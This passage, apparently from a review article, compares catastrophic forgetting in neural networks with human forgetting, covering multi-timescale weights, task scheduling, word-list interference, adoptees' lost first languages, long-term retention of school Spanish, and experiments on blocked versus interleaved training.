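$$\omega_i(t+1) = \gamma_i\,\omega_i(t) - \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

$\alpha_i$ is the subweight's learning rate, and $\gamma_i$ is the fraction of its value it keeps at each step. Every subweight receives the same gradient. Fast subweights learn and fade quickly, while slow ones accumulate the part of the gradient that persists.

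Suppose a single weight has to match a target that has long been 1, switches to −1 for five steps, and then returns to 1. In the last row of the table, the slow part has a learning rate of 0.02 and never decays, and the fast part has a learning rate of 0.5 and keeps 90% of its value at each step.

| Learner | Before the switch | After five steps on −1 | After three steps back on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
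| One weight, learning rate 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| One weight, learning rate 0.52 | 1.00 | −0.95 | 0.78 |
| Slow part plus fast part | 1.00 | −0.68 | 0.90 |

A weight with a low learning rate hardly adapts to the new target, while one with a high learning rate adapts but then has to relearn the old value almost from scratch. In the combined weight, the fast part does most of the adapting and the slow part falls only to 0.91, so the weight recovers the old value quickly.

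The full method uses a range of time scales chosen to match 1/f noise and adjusts the learning rates by tracking how uncertain each subweight is. On an artificial regression problem whose true weights drifted as 1/f noise, the exact version explained 25.7% more of the variance than the best setting of ordinary gradient descent. An approximation that needs less computation, and is practical for large networks, did 96.9% as well. Jones and colleagues also tested the approximation on a stream of handwritten digits, where it outperformed gradient descent with momentum by 2.4% when the mix of digits drifted as 1/f noise and by 1.4% when the digits came in random order.

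Jones and colleagues note that they built these streams to match the method's assumptions. The tests also measure performance only on the next example, so they provide stronger evidence that the method follows changes well than that it preserves a task through a long absence. In 2024, Jones and colleagues addressed retention more directly by training a deep network on tasks that recur at different rates. Jones reported in January 2026 that networks trained this way have forgetting curves like those of people.

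### Choosing run lengths and handling switches

The best run length depends on what the learner has to do. In experiments by Mayo and colleagues, longer runs gave higher average accuracy on the task being trained, because the learner had fewer switches to recover from. A learner that might face either task at any moment needs shorter runs. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared tasks lasting 50, 200 and 400 rounds of training for programs that learn from rewards. Averaged over the methods, forgetting increased with task length in every environment.

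Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, looked for the run length that keeps a network as close as possible to mastering two tasks at once. The tasks assigned yes-or-no labels to the same 128 inputs but disagreed on a fraction $r$ of them. The network received no context signal, so it could not label those inputs correctly for both tasks.

Across 9,720 simulations, disagreement between the tasks ($r$) limited how well the network could do. How close it came to that limit depended mainly on the product of learning rate and run length, so halving the learning rate allows runs about twice as long. The best value of this product was roughly proportional to $r^{-1.18}$. At a fixed learning rate, doubling the disagreement therefore reduces the best run length to less than half. When the tasks mostly agreed, run length made little difference.

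A learner that can detect a switch can also reset its momentum to zero. Mayo and colleagues found that doing this at each switch, with runs of ten passes, reduced forgetting and raised accuracy within the runs. Momentum would be expected to cause trouble because, as Jones shows in *Learning at Multiple Timescales*, it is mathematically equivalent to splitting each weight into a slow part and a fast part with a negative learning rate. The slow part overshoots, the fast part offsets it, and the weight keeps moving in the old direction as the fast part fades. Momentum helps when gradients keep reversing from step to step, but not right after a switch.

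The learner can also choose when to switch. In *Energy Weighted Learning Progress Guided Interleaved Multi-Task Learning* (Say et al., 2025), a simulated robot arm learned to predict what happens when it pushes an object, hits one at twice the speed, or places one on top of another. Before each round of training, the program checked how quickly its error on each task had recently been falling. It usually chose the task that was improving fastest, but one time in ten it picked another at random.

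This gave lower errors than training in three long blocks, whichever of the six orders the blocks came in. It also did better than choosing tasks at random or training a separate network for each task. The largest gain was in stacking, the most complex task, and there was little gain in hitting.

Choosing tasks by improvement does not in itself protect old ones. The rule gives a task no credit when its error is rising, so forgetting a task does not make the rule choose it again. However, the random choices bring back each of the two neglected tasks about once every 20 rounds. Say and colleagues did not test the rule without the random choices, so some of its advantage over blocked training may come from them.

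A second version of the rule also considers energy, which Say and colleagues measured by how active the network's units were. It scores each task as

$$\frac{e^{k\,\times\,\text{progress}}}{\text{energy}}$$

and picks the highest score. A small $k$ favours tasks that cost little energy, and a large $k$ favours tasks that are improving fast. With $k = 1.2$, the program used less energy than under the first rule and its errors were nearly as low. Smaller values saved more energy but made the predictions worse.

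The choice of task also mattered less in a larger network. Choosing by improvement was clearly better than choosing at random when the network had about 800 weights, but the two methods performed almost equally well when it had about 5,200.

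## What people forget when an experience stops returning

Networks can retain tasks that recur often enough, and much of everyday experience does recur. These facts don't establish the fourth premise, that recurrence is what preserves human memory. If that premise is true, people should forget what they knew once it stops recurring, especially when they learn something else in its place.

### The word-list experiment

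The claim that people forget less than networks rests largely on an experiment that the psychologists Barnes and Underwood published in 1959. According to *APECS* (McLaren, 1993), people learned to pair eight nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal". Once they knew every pair, they learned a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives, such as "dax" with "keen".

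In Delprato's (1968) *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall*, different groups stopped after 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials on the second list, then had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each syllable, one from each list. Asking for both meant that people did not have to choose between the old answer and the new one. Recall of the first list declined steadily with practice on the second, and had dropped to about 50% by the time people knew more than 90% of the second. Results from control groups suggested that time alone did not cause the decline.

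McCloskey and Cohen gave the same problem to a network with inputs for the syllable and the list and outputs for the adjectives. The network forgot nearly all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. When training alternated between the lists, it learned both perfectly.

A simpler network, without hidden units, illustrates the loss. Suppose each syllable and each list has its own input, all weights start at zero, and training on each list continues until every answer is right. After the first list, the inputs for that list and "dax" together produce an output of 1 for "regal". On the second list, "dax" must no longer produce "regal", so training lowers the weight between them, but recalling the first list depends on that weight too. When the inputs for the first list and "dax" are active again, the output for "regal" is only 0.12, the same as with any other syllable,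 while the output for "keen" is 0.89. The list input is a context signal, but it can't prevent the loss because all eight pairs in the list share it.

To retain both lists, a network needs hidden units that respond to a particular syllable in a particular list. In McLaren's simulations, ordinary training protected the first list with such units only when the lists alternated. McLaren then changed the learning rule so that each pair had its own hidden unit. When the second list contradicted a pair, training made that unit harder to activate instead of erasing its connection to the answer. The network then retained all eight original pairs without further training on them.

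The comparison between people and the network is fair in that both had information about which list a question referred to. But the people already knew the adjectives and had years of practice at learning, whereas the network had no earlier training. People could also think back to the first list while studying the second, which would be a form of replay.

The type of material may also have favoured people. In a later experiment with pairs of nonsense syllables, people who learned lists with a pattern suffered more interference than people who learned arbitrary pairs. Barnes and Underwood used arbitrary pairs, so they may have tested people when they least resemble a network.

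Even so, people remembered about half of a list that was not repeated, and repetition can't explain this unless they rehearsed the list in their heads. But they were tested soon after learning, so the result doesn't show what happens over years.

### Disuse, replacement and loss of access

People can lose a skill because they stop using it, because new learning overwrites it, or because they can't retrieve what they still have stored. Of these, only overwriting is interference in the sense that applies to networks. An ordinary network's weights don't change while it is idle, so it can't forget through disuse alone. Mayo and colleagues attribute human forgetting to both the passage of time and interference from other tasks.

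Delprato's experiment suggests that some of the words people seemed to forget in word-list studies were still in memory but hard to recall. After learning two lists, some people tried 12 times to recall the first, without being told the right answers. On a later written test, they remembered more of that list than people who had not practiced recalling it. The practice did not help people who had learned only one list, which suggests that it helped the others by reducing interference from the second list's answers.

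To separate the effects of disuse from those of overwriting, one would compare people who stopped using a skill and learned a substitute with people who stopped and learned none. People adopted abroad and people who took language courses at school provide a rough version of this comparison.

### Children who change languages

Children adopted into another country experience something close to strict blocked training. They hear one language for months or years, and then almost exclusively another. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017) reports that those old enough to speak begin forgetting words within months and remember nothing of the language as adults. *When adopted children forget their birth language* (The Conversation) reports that this happens even to children adopted at nine.

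In 2003, Christophe Pallier and colleagues reported on young adults in France who had been born in Korea and adopted between the ages of three and nine. The adoptees heard sentences in several languages and could not tell which were Korean. Brain scans showed no difference between their responses to Korean and those of French people who had never been exposed to it.

Pallier (2017) suggests that continued use of a first language prevents people from learning a second one perfectly. The brain's language circuits may gradually stabilize as a child learns the first language, without losing the ability to change. If so, the circuits could adapt fully to a second language if the child stopped using the first. This would be a human case of overwriting, which continued use of the first language would normally prevent.

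Later studies did find traces. Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, scanned girls adopted from China into French-speaking families. *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, a follow-up with the same participants, lists 21 adoptees, 12 Chinese–French bilinguals and 10 girls who spoke only French. The adoptees were 10 to 17 years old and had left China at 6 to 25 months. They had not heard Chinese for 12.6 years on average, yet when they compared tones, the pitch patterns that can change a word's meaning in Chinese, they used the same region on the left side of the brain as the bilinguals. The girls who spoke only French used a region on the right.

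These children more likely showed a trace because of the task than because they had learned more. Telling tones apart tests a specific skill from infancy, whereas whole sentences also require words and grammar, which the adoptees may have lost. Greater learning is an unlikely explanation because Pallier's participants had lived with Korean for longer, and all of them had heard it throughout their first year, the period Pierce and colleagues consider especially important.

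Traces also appear when people are not trying to listen. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* (Norrman, Bylund and Thierry, 2021) studied 19 young adults adopted from China to Sweden at between 5 and 48 months of age. It recorded their brains' automatic response to an odd sound in a repetitive series while they watched a silent film. Like native Chinese speakers, and unlike native Swedish speakers, the adoptees responded more strongly to a change of Chinese tone than to a change of Swedish vowel.

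Adoptees with stronger responses to the tones did not have weaker responses to the Swedish vowels. Such a trade-off might be expected if the two languages competed for the same circuits. Norrman and colleagues also found brain rhythms in the adoptees that they interpret as a sign that the brain actively suppresses the old sounds, although this evidence is indirect. If they are right, the brain sets the old sounds aside instead of overwriting them, much as McLaren's network did with its first list.

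A forgotten first language may also have lasting effects on the brain's structure. In *The hidden architecture of forgotten first languages in the human brain* (Petrova, 2026), scans of 36 Chinese adoptees showed language pathways spread more evenly across the two sides of the brain than in people who grew up with only French. Mandarin–French bilinguals showed the same pattern. But the groups exposed to Mandarin were of Asian descent and the others mostly were not, so ancestry could explain some of the difference. The pathways may also reflect early brain development rather than anything still remembered.

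### Relearning the sounds of a first language

Relearning shows whether such traces are useful. Choi and colleagues compared 29 Dutch adults who had been adopted from Korea, aged 23 to 41, with 29 Dutch adults who had never learned Korean. Fourteen of the adoptees had left Korea before they were six months old, and the other 15 had left when they were between 17 months and almost six years old.

Over 10 to 12 days, both groups practised telling apart three Korean consonants that all resemble a Dutch "t". They began at the same level, but the adoptees improved faster, especially in the first half of the training. Korean listeners judged that the adoptees' pronunciation also improved more, although nobody had trained them to produce the sounds. Adoptees who had left Korea as babies did as well as those who had left later.

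The adoptees did no better than the controls on a test of Korean words that children know, scoring 46% to the controls' 48%. The test measured recognition, so it doesn't rule out faster relearning of words. In an earlier study of people who had been taking Korean courses for about two years, adoptees were no better at hearing the sounds than their classmates. The advantage in relearning sounds may appear only at the start, before other learners catch up.

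An adoptee who can't understand a single sentence may therefore still retain traces of the language. As in networks that relearn an old task quickly, performance can collapse while some of the underlying knowledge survives. However, the clearest evidence concerns speech sounds, which infants learn when the brain is especially responsive to them. Knowledge of these sounds may last for reasons that don't apply to most of what people learn.

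### School Spanish after decades

Unlike adoptees, who lose one language while learning another, people who stop using the Spanish they learned at school usually don't learn a new language in its place, because they go on speaking the one they already had. In *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested reading, vocabulary and grammar in 733 people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier.

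People's knowledge of Spanish declined for the first three to six years after their courses ended, then stayed level for up to 30 years before a final decline. Those who had taken more Spanish or got better grades remembered more throughout. Bahrick called the lasting portion "permastore" and found no sign that ordinary interference affected it.

The final decline may be due more to age than to the length of the gap. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope make this point about a similar study of memory for names and faces, in which people tested after 47 years were in their late sixties.

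Continued practice can't explain much of this retention. Most people had read, spoken or heard so little Spanish since school that Bahrick could not detect any effect of practice, and too few had practised enough to show whether it would have helped. Some of what they knew may also have stayed in use through English, which shares many word roots with Spanish. Anyone who knows "family", for example, can easily recognise "familia".

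*Fifty Years of Language Maintenance and Language Dominance in Bilingual Hispanic Immigrants* (Bahrick, Hall and colleagues, 1994) tested 801 Cuban and Mexican immigrants to the United States and found no evidence that they had lost any Spanish over 50 years. This shows that immersion in a new language need not erase an old one, but many of the immigrants probably kept speaking Spanish with family and friends, so recurrence could explain the result.

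Motor skills are the popular example of memory that lasts without practice. People who haven't ridden a bicycle for years can usually still ride one, but few of them have learned a conflicting way to steer in the meantime, and walking and running keep their sense of balance in use. Motor skills can also suffer when practice does conflict. Constant repetition of one movement can blur the separate responses of the brain areas that serve a limb, causing focal dystonia, a loss of coordination in that limb. Therapists have reportedly treated it by having patients practise a mixture of exercises.

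### Whether people forget catastrophically

The cases differ in several ways at once.

| What people learned | Age when it stopped returning | Did something replace it? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list of word pairs | Mostly adult | Yes | About half, soon after |
| Adoptees' first language | Infancy to nine | Yes | Little or no usable language, some traces of its sounds |
| School Spanish | Mostly teens | No | A large part, for decades |
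| Immigrants' Spanish | Probably never stopped | Partly | No measurable loss |

The adoptees support the fourth premise, because they stopped hearing their first language and lost the use of it. Spanish learned in school counts against the premise in its simplest form, because people retained much of it for decades with hardly any practice. The two results would be compatible if recurrence mainly keeps a skill from being replaced, and matters less when nothing replaces it.

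Age could also explain why the adoptees forgot more than the Spanish students. The adoptees were young children when they changed languages, while the students were mostly teenagers, whose brains may retain what they have learned more firmly. Depth of learning also affects how much people retain, as the differences among Bahrick's students show, but it can't explain why the adoptees lost more, because a nine-year-old speaks Korean far better than most students speak Spanish after a few courses. Separating the effects of age and replacement would require studying people who changed languages completely as adults and then had no contact with their first language.

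Mayo and colleagues state flatly that people "do forget catastrophically", which is a fair description of what adoptees can do in their first language. The more common view is that people forget gradually and that new learning rarely wipes out old learning. The word-list experiment supports this view, and the adoptees don't clearly contradict it. Adoptees lose their first language over months while they learn another, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network lost its first list before it had learned anything from the second. It is also unclear how much of the adoptees' loss comes from the new language and how much from disuse.

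Mayo and colleagues' explanation, that people still accumulate knowledge through consolidation and repeated experience, fits the Spanish results better. Bahrick likewise suggested that knowledge becomes permanent during a long period of original training. Recurrence may therefore have much of its effect while people are still learning and become less necessary afterwards, as the results from Davidson and Mozer's network also suggest. But students who take Spanish for longer get more practice as well as more repetition over time, so Bahrick's results can't show which of the two makes the knowledge last.

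## Tasks that people learn better in blocks

In several experiments, people learned two tasks better one at a time than when the tasks alternated. These results are a serious objection to explaining human memory by interleaving. If the recurrence of earlier material during learning did much to protect human memory, people should learn best when tasks alternate, as standard networks do, because blocked training causes catastrophic interference in those networks.

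The objection combines the claim that people retain one task through a long run of training on another with the claim that frequent switching makes the tasks harder to learn. Most of the experiments have only one test, at the end, so a low score could reflect either forgetting or poor learning.

### Two gardens

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, asked people to decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The computer-generated trees varied across five levels of leafiness and five of branchiness. In one garden only leafiness affected how well a tree grew, and in the other only branchiness did. Participants had to learn this by trial and error. On each trial they saw a picture of the garden, which served as a context signal, and then a tree. They chose whether to plant it and saw how many points it earned.

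About 200 people did 200 training trials for each garden. One group switched gardens once, after 200 trials. Other groups switched every 20 trials, every two trials or at random. Everyone then took a test on new trees, without feedback and with the gardens in random order.

The group that had switched only once scored highest, 0.47 standard deviations above the random-order group and 0.80 above the group that switched every two trials. It was ahead even on test trials right after a switch, although the other groups had practised switching far more.

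The errors suggest that people in the random-order group tended to use one rule for both gardens. They let the irrelevant feature influence their choices more than the blocked group did, as if they were planting any tree with plenty of leaves and branches overall. Across the 25 types of tree, that rule gives the right answer about 80% of the time in each garden, so a learner who ignores the garden still does fairly well.

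Flesch and colleagues trained an image network on the same task, with the gardens visible in the pictures. When the trials came in random order, the network became nearly perfect on both rules. After blocked training, it had mastered the second rule, but its accuracy on the first had fallen to chance.

The analysis excluded people who scored 55% or less on the test. This cutoff doesn't explain the result, because someone who had forgotten the first rule entirely and applied the second in both gardens would still have scored about 75% and been included.

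Prior knowledge explains some of the difference between the adults and the network. The adults had seen trees all their lives, while the network started with random weights and needed 10,000 examples of each task. In a second experiment, participants first arranged the trees by similarity. Those who already arranged them by leafiness and branchiness benefited more from blocked training. Flesch and colleagues then gave their network comparable prior knowledge by having it use features from another network, which had learned to compress and redraw pictures of trees. With these features, their network forgot less of the first rule, but it still forgot a good deal.

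The advantage of blocked training also depended on the rules. When the correct choice depended on leafiness and branchiness together, in a way that is hard to put into words, the groups' test scores did not differ. People who had trained in blocks still learned the boundary between good and bad trees more accurately, but they made more random errors.

### Stories, weddings and coloured shapes

In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, Beukers, Collin and colleagues (2024) had people read 200 short stories a sentence at a time and predict what would come next. Each story was set in either a café or a brew house. The same events happened in both places, but an event that led to one outcome in the café led to the alternative in the brew house. For the first 160 stories, the setting changed after every story for some people and after every 40 for others. The last 40 stories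 came in random order for everyone.

On those last stories, people who had read in blocks predicted 88% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 59% for people who had alternated and 50% expected from guessing. In a preregistered repeat, the figures were 90% and 65%. Many participants failed the attention checks, including more than half in the repeat, but the blocked groups still did better when everyone was included.

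Beukers and colleagues told another group to pay attention to the setting and printed it in bold in every sentence, but accuracy under alternation reached only 68%. People who alternated had therefore not simply overlooked the setting.

They also trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps in a sequence. It learned both patterns from alternating stories, but after each block of 40 it treated every story as if it followed that block's pattern. People's accuracy also dropped sharply at the first change of setting, but only slightly at later ones. The third block returned to the first setting, so the small drop there shows that people had kept most of the first pattern while reading 40 stories that contradicted it.

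A version with animated films of invented wedding customs extended the test to the next day. People watched 24 films on the first day, in blocks or alternating, and 12 more on the second before answering questions. The blocked groups did better in all three samples. But the films on the second day reminded both groups of the customs, so the result shows little about what people would have remembered the next day without those films.

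Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, tested whether people could combine what they had learned. Each of 25 coloured shapes stood for a place on the screen. In one version, colour gave either the horizontal or the vertical position, and shape gave the other. People trained on nine of the coloured shapes and then placed the other 16. The blocked group saw one colour in every shape and then one shape in every colour, or the other way round, while the interleaved group saw the same nine in random order.

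Among people who had learned the training examples, 47 of 58 in the blocked group could place the new ones, compared with 36 of 60 in the interleaved group. Standard networks also learned the training examples, but only one of 118 could place the new ones. The networks' problem was generalization rather than forgetting, so this experiment is weaker evidence about interference than the other two. Its blocks were also very short, with runs of about five examples, and all nine examples appeared in each of 14 rounds.

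### Experiments in which blocks did not help

People sometimes need interleaving. In *Interleaving facilitates the rapid formation of distributed representations*, Zhou, Tandoc and colleagues chose a task that depends on the hippocampus. They suspected that the brain stores related items there in overlapping groups of cells, much as a neural network stores them in shared weights. Interleaved exposure helped people quickly notice what items had in common, and only interleaved exposure let them infer links between items from regularities in what they had seen.

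*Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* (Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training order designed to hinder a small neural network also hindered people. In the experiment, 200 people saw clouds of moving dots. Most of the dots were yellow or blue, and many drifted up or down. Participants had to press one key for yellow dots moving up or blue dots moving down, and another key for the other two combinations. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) rule, in which neither colour nor direction alone determines the answer.

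One group of 50 saw mostly one colour (or one direction) early in training and mostly the other later. The table shows how many people scored above 65% in this group and in a group that saw all the combinations throughout, with easy and hard trials in random order.

| Order of training | Last 20 training trials | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One feature blocked | 63% | 16% |
| All combinations mixed | 46% | 40% |

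The test had only 16 trials, so about one person in ten would pass by guessing. The 16% is therefore not far above the rate expected if nobody had learned anything useful for the test. Nearly all the networks passed at the end of blocked training, but none passed the test. They still performed no better than chance after a thousand times as much further training on the full task.

Strittmatter and colleagues attribute the contrast with the garden experiment to their task having a single rule, which requires people to combine two features. This can't be the whole explanation, because the task can also be described as two reversed rules, with colour signalling which one applies, and the café and brew house stories had the same kind of reversal. Those stories changed setting abruptly, named it plainly and returned to each setting once during training. The dots changed gradually, their colours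 were sometimes hard to judge, and training lasted only 100 trials. Any of these differences might explain why people failed.

Results can also depend on when people are tested. In *The influence of blocked versus interleaved training regimes and sleep*, Habibi, Senoussi and colleagues (2025) taught people three ways to sort insects, each based on a different body part. In the first experiment, a planet's colour told people which rule to use before each insect appeared. Late in training, accuracy was 80% in the blocked group and 67% in the interleaved group. In the mixed test that followed, it was 75% and 73%. Learning in blocks had looked better partly because people could keep using one rule from trial to trial.

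In the second experiment, people saw the insect first and then a meaningful label, such as "cold" or "warm," that indicated how to sort it. This time the blocked group kept its lead both in the first test and 24 hours later. The experiments differed in both the order of presentation and the labels, so it isn't clear which change preserved the advantage.

Habibi and colleagues expected a night's sleep to help the interleaved groups in particular. Accuracy stayed level overnight in the first experiment and fell in the second, with no sign that interleaved learners gained more. No group stayed awake for the same period, so the study can't separate the effect of sleep from the effect of time.

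### When people overwrite a rule

Unlike these comparisons, *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how much of a first task people lose by learning a second. Participants trained on one task, then another, and then returned to the first. They learned where on a circular dial six imaginary plants grew in summer and in winter. A single rule linked the seasons. For example, every plant's winter place might be 120 degrees clockwise from its summer place.

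After 120 trials, six new plants appeared, and participants were not told that the task had changed. The rule stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30 degrees for another, and shifted by 180 degrees for a third. After another 120 trials, everyone went back to the first six plants. They now received feedback only on the summer places, so they had to rely on their memory of the rule. For each person, a matching network trained on the same trials in the same order.

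When the rule shifted by 30 degrees, the networks learned the second task quickly and then applied the new rule to the old plants. When it shifted by 180 degrees, they learned more slowly but went back to the old rule without difficulty. People showed the same pattern in a weaker form. When the shift was small, their accuracy dropped less when the new plants appeared, but they were more likely to apply the new rule to the old plants.

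The geometry of the answers explains the networks' behaviour. An answer consists of four numbers, two coordinates for summer and two for winter. The answers that obey one rule lie on a plane in this four-dimensional space. If two rules differ by an angle $\Delta$, the angle between their planes is $\Delta/2$. A 30-degree shift therefore separates the planes by only 15 degrees, while a 180-degree shift makes them perpendicular.

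With planes so close together, the network can reuse the same hidden units and slightly change how they drive the output. The old plants rely on the same units, so their winter places move too. With perpendicular planes, the network has to build new representations and leaves the old ones unchanged. The amount of damage also depends on how one measures it. A network that switches completely to a rule 30 degrees away has lost the old rule, but its answers are only 30 degrees off, which fits the earlier finding that networks lose little when tasks are very similar.

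Of the 80 people in the 30-degree group who had learned the second rule, 38 mostly used it for the old plants, and the other 42 went back to the first rule. Holton and colleagues call the 38 lumpers and the 42 splitters.

| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy when the new plants arrived (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter place they had never been shown | 0.81 | 0.69 |
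| Accuracy on summer places, which had to be memorised | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Plants correctly assigned to the first or second half of the study | 76% | 90% |

Lumpers were better at using what the plants had in common, and splitters were better at remembering individual plants. Changing the size of a network's starting weights produced a similar contrast. Networks with small starting weights built compact representations that the two tasks shared, which helped them transfer the rule but led them to overwrite it. Networks with larger starting weights kept the plants more distinct, so they transferred the rule less well but overwrote it less.

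This is some of the clearest evidence that people can overwrite a task within minutes, as networks do. Part of the effect could also be reasonable inference, since someone who has watched the rule change for six plants might conclude that it has changed for all of them. Because everyone trained in blocks, the experiment doesn't show whether interleaving would have protected the first rule.

### A task signal that lags behind

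Unlike people, a standard network learns the garden task worse in blocks than with mixed training. During a block the garden never changes, so the network can reduce its loss without using the garden as a cue, and it later applies the second rule in every garden. Mixed training forces it to use the cue. In simulations of a simplified version of the task, Flesch and colleagues found that about a fifth of the hidden units specialised in one task under mixed training, and none did under blocked training.

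Their model of human learners changes this in two ways. The first is a sluggish task signal, which carries over part of its value from earlier trials. In a simple version,

$$s_t = (1-a)\,c_t + a\,s_{t-1}$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the task is present on trial $t$ and 0 if it is not, $s_t$ is the signal that the network receives, and $a$ is the fraction carried over. If $a$ is 0.8, the signal for a new task starts at about 0.2 after a long run on the old one, then climbs to 0.36, 0.49 and so on. The table gives the signal's average strength for the task actually in progress under the four schedules of the garden experiment. The signal for the wrong task makes up the rest.

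| Schedule | Average signal for the correct task |
|---|---|
| One switch after 200 trials | 0.99 |
| A switch every 20 trials | 0.80 |
| A switch every 2 trials | 0.56 |
| Random order | 0.60 |

With frequent switches, the network receives nearly the same mixture of signals in either garden, so it tends to settle on a compromise rule for both. In the calculation, switching every two trials also gives slightly worse results than random order. Flesch and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction in people.

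The second change is a Hebbian step after each gradient step. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between units that are active together, and here it links each task signal to the hidden units that carry the feature relevant to that task. Eventually one garden's signal switches on the units for leafiness and switches off those for branchiness, while the other garden's signal does the reverse. In this arrangement, called context gating, a unit that is switched off contributes nothing to the answer, so gradient steps on the current task don't change its incoming or outgoing weights. Training on the second task therefore can't overwrite what the network learned on the first.

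The Hebbian step explains what people retain after blocked training, and the lag explains their trouble with interleaved training. Flesch and colleagues built the model to reproduce this pattern, so its success mainly shows that the explanation could work. Dekker and colleagues provide some independent support. When they added Hebbian gating to their networks, the networks placed the new coloured shapes better after blocked than after interleaved training, as people had.

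A lag could be useful outside the laboratory. Everyday activities usually continue for a while, so what a person was doing a moment ago is good evidence of what they are doing now.

### Starting afresh after a surprise

Beukers and colleagues propose that people store different patterns separately, and start a new store when their predictions fail badly. Their model keeps a set of possible explanations for the events it receives, each with its own record of which events follow which. After every event, it updates the probability of each explanation by multiplying how probable the explanation was beforehand by how well it predicted the event. In the model, the current explanation will probably continue, and explanations that have been used often are more probable than those used rarely. A new explanation always has a small chance.

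Suppose that after 40 stories in the café, the model gives the brew house outcome a probability of only 2%. A new explanation, with no expectations yet, would give it 50%. Suppose also that the model starts out 95% confident that the old explanation still applies. When the first brew house outcome arrives, the two products are

$$0.95\times 0.02 = 0.019 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05\times 0.5 = 0.025$$

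so the new explanation is already slightly ahead. After a second such outcome its probability is 97%. The model then records the brew house events separately and leaves its record of the café intact.

Alternating stories never produce such a large surprise. After a single café story, the model might give the brew house outcome a probability of 40%. The products are then 0.38 for the old explanation and 0.025 for a new one, so the model keeps the old explanation and adds the contradictory event to the same record. Its predictions drift towards 50–50, and from then on neither setting produces enough surprise for a split. A network that alternates between contradictory tasks without a context signal reaches the same compromise.

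If this is right, blocks should help more when they come early, because later blocks may not separate two settings that someone has already merged. Beukers and colleagues simulated this with the model they had already fitted and then tested it on people. One group read two blocks of 40 stories and then 80 alternating ones, another read the alternating stories first, and a third had the blocks in the middle. The group with early blocks did best, and the same happened in a second sample.

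The early group also practised switching just before the test. This could have helped, but it can't explain the result by itself, because people who alternated throughout practised switching even more and did poorly.

The model is less successful in other respects. Beukers and colleagues had to set it to ignore surprises at one point in each story, where the next event was random, to make it learn from blocks as people do. One version failed to predict which individuals would learn from alternating stories. Their recurrent network learned well from alternating stories with a single set of weights, so merging two patterns in one store does not necessarily prevent a learner from telling them apart. Some further constraint, such as a lagging task signal, may be needed to explain why people so often fail to learn from alternating stories.

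A learner that keeps a separate network for every situation can't reuse what the situations share, so after learning that cafés have customers and queues, it must learn the same about brew houses from scratch. In *Reconciling shared versus context-specific information in a neural network model* (2024), Lu, Nguyen and colleagues instead use one network for all situations, and each situation that the model infers adds its own random pattern of input to the hidden units. They tested the model on four curves, training it on one at a time. Each curve was the sum of a part common to all four and a part of its own.

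A standard network learned later curves faster but largely forgot the earlier ones. Separate networks forgot nothing, but each had to learn from scratch. Lu and colleagues' model learned later curves faster and forgot only a little. It also reproduced the advantage of blocked over alternating stories. A learner can therefore keep what it learns in different situations partly separate, but it still has to recognise which situation it is in.

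### Learning in context and learning in the weights

People may also use different kinds of learning for different tasks. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, model this with a distinction from research on language models. In-context learning happens when a network works out a task from examples in its current input while its weights stay fixed. It resembles holding a few examples in mind and spotting the rule. In-weight learning changes the weights through gradient steps based on the network's errors, and resembles gradual practice.

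Russin and colleagues trained a network on many small sorting problems until it could work out a new rule from examples alone. They then gave it unfamiliar problems and let it learn both in context and by changing its weights. When one feature determined the answer, the network usually found the rule in context and made few errors, so its weights hardly changed. When the answer depended on both features together, it made more errors, which caused larger changes to its weights.

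Which order worked better depended on the kind of learning the network used. It learned simple rules better from blocked examples, but it learned the other problems better from interleaved ones, because changing the weights in blocks overwrote what it had learned before. In an earlier experiment, people also learned better from blocking when there was a simple rule (by 0.47 standard deviations) and from interleaving when there was not (by 0.33). In both studies, a block contained examples from one category, such as all the short lines, rather than one complete task, so the results are only loosely comparable with those of the garden experiment.

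The network learned better from blocks because the examples in its earlier training had always been blocked. The simulation therefore suggests how people might come to learn better in blocks, since everyday experience also tends to stay with one activity for a while, but it doesn't show that in-context learning inherently favours them. Russin and colleagues also gave a version of the colour-and-shape task to existing language models, which hadn't been trained for this purpose, and these too did better with blocked examples.

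This explanation also implies that fast learning in blocks could reduce retention, because the weights change little when someone works out a rule quickly and makes few errors, which leaves less to remember later. Other work supports the general comparison between people and language models. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and a set of transformers (the type of network behind language models) on the same rule-learning task. Changes in the diversity and repetition of the examples had very similar effects on both.

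### What decides which order is better

People learn a rule better in blocks if they can put it into words, but experiments differ on how much this matters. Switching to a rule that combined both features reversed the advantage of blocks in the category experiment but only removed it in the garden experiment.

A context signal seems to be necessary but not sufficient. Without one, no learner could know which garden or setting applied in a mixed test. But people who alternated between café and brew house did badly even with the setting in bold, and people in the XOR experiment did badly despite the colour of the dots. People also have to learn that the signal matters. Blocks can help because everything else changes when the signal does, though mixed training offers more chances to compare contexts. An abrupt change after a long run may be easier to notice than a gradual one.

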